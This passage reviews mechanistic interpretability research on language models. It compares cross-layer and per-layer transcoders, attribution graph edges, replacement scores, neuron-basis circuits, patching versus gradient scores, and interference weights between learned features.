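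The per-layer graph has two important groups of late features at the word "or". One group promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs. The verb features receive edges from the earlier verbs in the list. The "sell" features receive edges from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and some directly from the licence's words. On this account, the model applies its general knowledge of language, and a few memorised links adjust the result.

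The cross-layer graph also has a feature for "sell" words and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list. Both get most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1 that represent single tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb group. On this account, the model just looks up a memorised text.

They then found that the verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the original model uses a direction for present-tense verbs, but it doesn't confirm the edges into those features. The researchers accept that the model may use a lookup here, and that the intermediate steps may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. They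 recommend blocking the signal between two layers as a test, since the behaviour should survive if the later layer only reinforces a feature that is already present.

They also measured how much each layer contributed to the top token on several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With per-layer transcoders, the running total grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. Part of this shift follows from the definition of an edge, because a cross-layer feature is assigned to the layer where it reads. If a feature reads at layer 1 and writes mostly at layer 20, its whole contribution counts towards layer 1. The same shift would appear whether the transcoder had merged many copies of one persistent feature, as its designers intended, or skipped real steps in the model's computation.

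The two Gemma transcoders also came from different groups and were trained differently. A comparison in GPT-2 small was better controlled, because the researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on the same data with a loss summed over all layers. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in all layers. All these results came from a one-week project, and the conflicting explanations concern a single text.

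### What the replacement score can decide

In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared several types of transcoder by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of to error nodes. On 260 prompts in GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically. The order was the same in Llama 3.2 1B.

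Some designs are meant to provide the same benefit with less compute. Adding a linear skip connection to a per-layer transcoder lowered its reconstruction error in GPT-2 small but generally didn't raise its replacement score. "Incremental" cross-layer transcoders, in which features share the weights that write to each layer, did about as well as per-layer transcoders, and adding a skip connection brought them about level with ordinary cross-layer transcoders.

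A replacement model can also move closer to the original's output while its graph becomes less complete. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a transcoder to match GPT-2's predictions, the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The replacement score can't settle the dispute over the licence text. A high score means that the graph relies little on error nodes, but the graph's steps may still differ from the model's. For example, the cross-layer graph of the Boolean network would get a perfect score even though it skips the second step.

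### The greater-than circuit with learned features

The greater-than task has a better understood mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. The 2023 study of this task found MLP neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. The interpretability company Goodfire studied the same task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features.

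Its researchers drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the largest edges into the ten most likely tokens. They then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and measured each feature's direct contribution to the logit of every possible answer. Both studies calculated this contribution by multiplying what a neuron or feature writes by the output direction for each year. The two studies therefore used nearly the same edge rule, and most of the difference between them comes from the nodes and how the researchers selected them. The rules differ in that a cross-layer feature's score also includes its predictions of later MLP outputs.

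The results match the earlier account in outline. The most influential features mostly sit in later layers and promote larger years. The feature with the largest edge into "18" is generally active just before later dates in chronologies, including one in Roman numerals. Many of the details differ:

| Starting years for which the feature contributes | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above about 12, and most strongly above 60 |
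| 6 to 14 | Above 10, up to about 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Small numbers, which works against the task |
| Odd years | Even numbers |

The first feature in the table can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790, whereas the original neurons depended more clearly on the starting year. The feature for even numbers is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

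Lindsey and colleagues attribute the narrow features to how sparse training rewards transcoders, which also favoured the lookup table in the Boolean network. Feature selection also contributed, because Goodfire chose every feature from a single prompt, which made features for starting years near 11 likely to rank highly. Averaging over many years might have removed some of the odd features. The analysis covered only features at the final token, so it supports the earlier account of the last step but does not test the edges that bring the starting year to that token.

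Transcoder graphs of addition differ from other accounts in a similar way. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The transcoder graphs instead contain features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can match a model on each prompt while breaking up geometric structure visible only across many prompts.

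### More accurate edges, but in which model?

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that draws attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They write that transcoder graphs provide "more accurate edges" than SAE feature circuits. Gradient methods only estimate the direct effect of one SAE feature on another, they argue, but a backward pass through the frozen replacement model computes the direct effect between transcoder features exactly.

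This exactness applies to the replacement model on one prompt. Suppose removing a feature would lower some later signal in the original model by 1. A gradient estimate of 0.8 would be inexact, but a transcoder edge of 0.5 could describe the transcoder exactly and still be further from the effect in the original model.

Hanna and colleagues did not test the two kinds of edge against each other. Their two demonstrations in Gemma-2-2B both intervene on groups of features. In the first, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the "Texas" features and strengthening the "California" ones changed the top answer from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%). In the second, suppressing features for Spanish made the model continue a Spanish sentence in English. These results support the feature labels, but a graph with poorly scored edges could have contained the same features.

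For a direct test, researchers could change one sender in the original model, let the attention patterns respond, and compare the resulting change at the receiver with the change the edge predicts. They could run this test separately on SAE graphs and transcoder graphs, so the two kinds of graph wouldn't need matching features.

### Corrected edges that explained little

David Udell replicated the 2024 method of Marks and colleagues, which subtracts indirect routes from the derivative, in GPT-2 small. The aim was to explain individual predictions in full. For each of five prompts, Udell looked at the feature with the largest effect on the prediction:

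| Prompt | Top continuation | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

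Only the features for the closing parenthesis and for "question" clearly matched the model's top continuation, and the edges into them explained little. The strongest edges into the parenthesis feature came from two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features also had strong edges into the "question" feature, although the two prompts are unrelated.

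Double counting the route through attention and then the MLP is probably not the cause, because Udell lists that route separately among the paths to remove, and subtracting each listed path once leaves the correct skip connection. Even an edge with the right score can explain nothing if nobody can say what the feature at its other end represents.

The baseline is a more likely cause. Udell multiplied each gradient by the feature's full activation, so features that are active on almost any text could score highly. Comparing two similar prompts would remove features that are equally active on both. Udell concludes that graphs probably need features that span several layers, but didn't run a cross-layer transcoder on the five prompts. The result is a reason for caution in using this method on single prompts, but only weak evidence for cross-layer transcoders.

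### Do edge scores predict interventions?

Researchers can avoid a trained dictionary by using the MLPs' own neurons as nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

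They scored neurons and edges with relevance patching, which freezes attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity before taking a gradient. It also halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply. For example, if a neuron outputs $x \cdot x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18. Halving the gradient reduces this to 9, the amount the output would lose if the input were removed.

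To compare edge scores, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them. One score included every route through other neurons. Another held the intermediate MLPs constant, so it measured only the direct effect. A third used integrated gradients. They kept the strongest edges under each score, dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and ablated the dropped neurons in the original model. The direct scores did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

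Because the ablation removed whole neurons, each neuron left in the circuit kept all its connections, even low-scoring ones, to the other remaining neurons. The experiment therefore shows that direct scores select a better set of neurons, but it does not confirm any particular edge. Direct scores may do better because scores covering all routes are redundant. A signal that passes through four neurons in a row has three direct edges, but six pairs of neurons where one affects the other. A fixed number of edges chosen by all-route scores would therefore cover fewer separate chains.

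For heads and MLPs, the choice of derivative mattered less. On the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1, the average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.08 for both relevance patching and EAP, and 0.10 for EAP-IG.

Arora and colleagues also traced the question about Dallas in the instruction-tuned version of the model. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". The groups match those in Anthropic's earlier cross-layer graph of a different model, and steering five of the six changed the top answer. The path from Dallas to Texas to Austin therefore appears with different models and different nodes. The agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected and grouped the neurons by hand with the earlier account in mind. In Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder graph also contains paths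 that lead directly from Dallas to Austin.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compared gradients with real patching on individual features, using cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. An average prompt activated about 4,200 features in Llama and 5,200 in Gemma, counting each token position separately. Patching a feature, which means replacing its activation with its value on a second prompt, had a nonzero effect for only about 255 of them in Llama (6%) and 185 in Gemma (4%).

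The gradient score multiplies the change in what a feature writes by the gradient at each place that receives it, then adds the results. Chen and colleagues kept the highest-scoring features under each method and measured the KL divergence from the original model. These are the results on IOI, where lower is better:

| Features kept | Llama, real patching | Llama, gradient | Gemma, real patching | Gemma, gradient |
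|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 800 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Real patching selected a better set of 50 features than the gradient did, but it soon ran out of nonzero scores, and beyond about 200 features its ranking was close to random. The gradient still distinguished useful features from useless ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy and to other features compensating for the change. Numerical rounding could also hide very small effects. Many features that have no measurable effect when removed individually still matter as a group, so a patching score of zero isn't a good reason to discard a feature.

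They also measured interactions between pairs of features by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. In Llama, a feature for tokens starting with "J" had a positive interaction with a feature for given names (+0.156) and a negative one with a feature for "Jacob" (−0.375), probably because the "J" and "Jacob" features carry overlapping information. Taking positive interactions into account when choosing 50 features lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. The edges in an attribution graph add up at each receiver's input, so no single edge can represent such an interaction.

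### Edges on one prompt and weights for every prompt

An attribution graph describes a single run. Lindsey and colleagues note that it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. For a more general description, researchers can look at the weights between features. Leaving attention aside, the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ on one prompt is

$$a_s\, e_t^\top d_s,$$

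where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ the vector it writes and $e_t$ the vector that the target reads with. The product $e_t^\top d_s$ is a global weight, which is the same on every prompt. It gives the effect that the source would have on the target's input per unit of activation, even if the two are never active together.

Many global weights exist only because features share a limited space. A residual stream with 256 dimensions has room for at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, so if thousands of features use it, most pairs overlap slightly. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/16 in size. Researchers call the resulting connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

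In 2026, Anthropic researchers measured such weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million global weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. In the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

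The researchers scored each weight by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities on average, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The weight for "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight was for "T", followed by "E", and both do follow "IN".

Large weights weren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights into the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. Effectiveness was a better guide than weight size overall, but some harmful weights were also fairly effective.

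Direct weights can also be misleading when an input affects a feature through two routes that cancel. One feature was active on line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights came from token positions. Position also affected the feature through attention, and the two contributions added up to a roughly constant value. Someone who read only the direct weights would have wrongly inferred that the feature depended on position in the text.

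Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The Transformer Circuits Thread study suggests that making the description much smaller would require better features rather than a better way of ranking weights.

An earlier way to filter global weights uses coactivation, meaning how often and how strongly two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues defined a version called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

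$$\text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; e_t^\top d_s,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. A global weight of 2 between features that are never active together gets a score of zero. A weight of 0.5 gets a score of 1.5 if the source's weighted average is 3.

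Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether these scores help predict the effects of interventions. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, two active features both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest weighted edges led to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to that for blue.

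Anthropic repeated the comparison on ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, with 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 expected from guessing. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, 0.381 when it also saw the features at the ends of the strongest weighted edges, and 0.355 when it was also given the output tokens that each feature promotes. The weighted edges helped, but they were far from enough to identify the right feature reliably. Because they are averages, they can also give a low score to a source that matters only on rare inputs. Anthropic calls the work preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample.

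TWERA ranks connections after training. A proposed alternative, the sparsely connected transcoder, limits them during training by letting each feature take input from only a few earlier features. The permitted connections are the same on every prompt, so the global graph could be small enough to read, and chance overlaps between unconnected features would have no effect. The limit might also discourage lookup tables, which can need more connections than the true circuit. In the Boolean network, the true circuit needs 12 connections, with two into each of the four first-layer neurons and four into the last. The four lookup features that detect a true answer need 16, because each takes all four inputs.

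A tight limit could also remove real connections. The one-layer transformer had more helpful global weights than parameters, at least with the features used, and a transcoder limited to a few connections per feature would have to leave out most of those weights.
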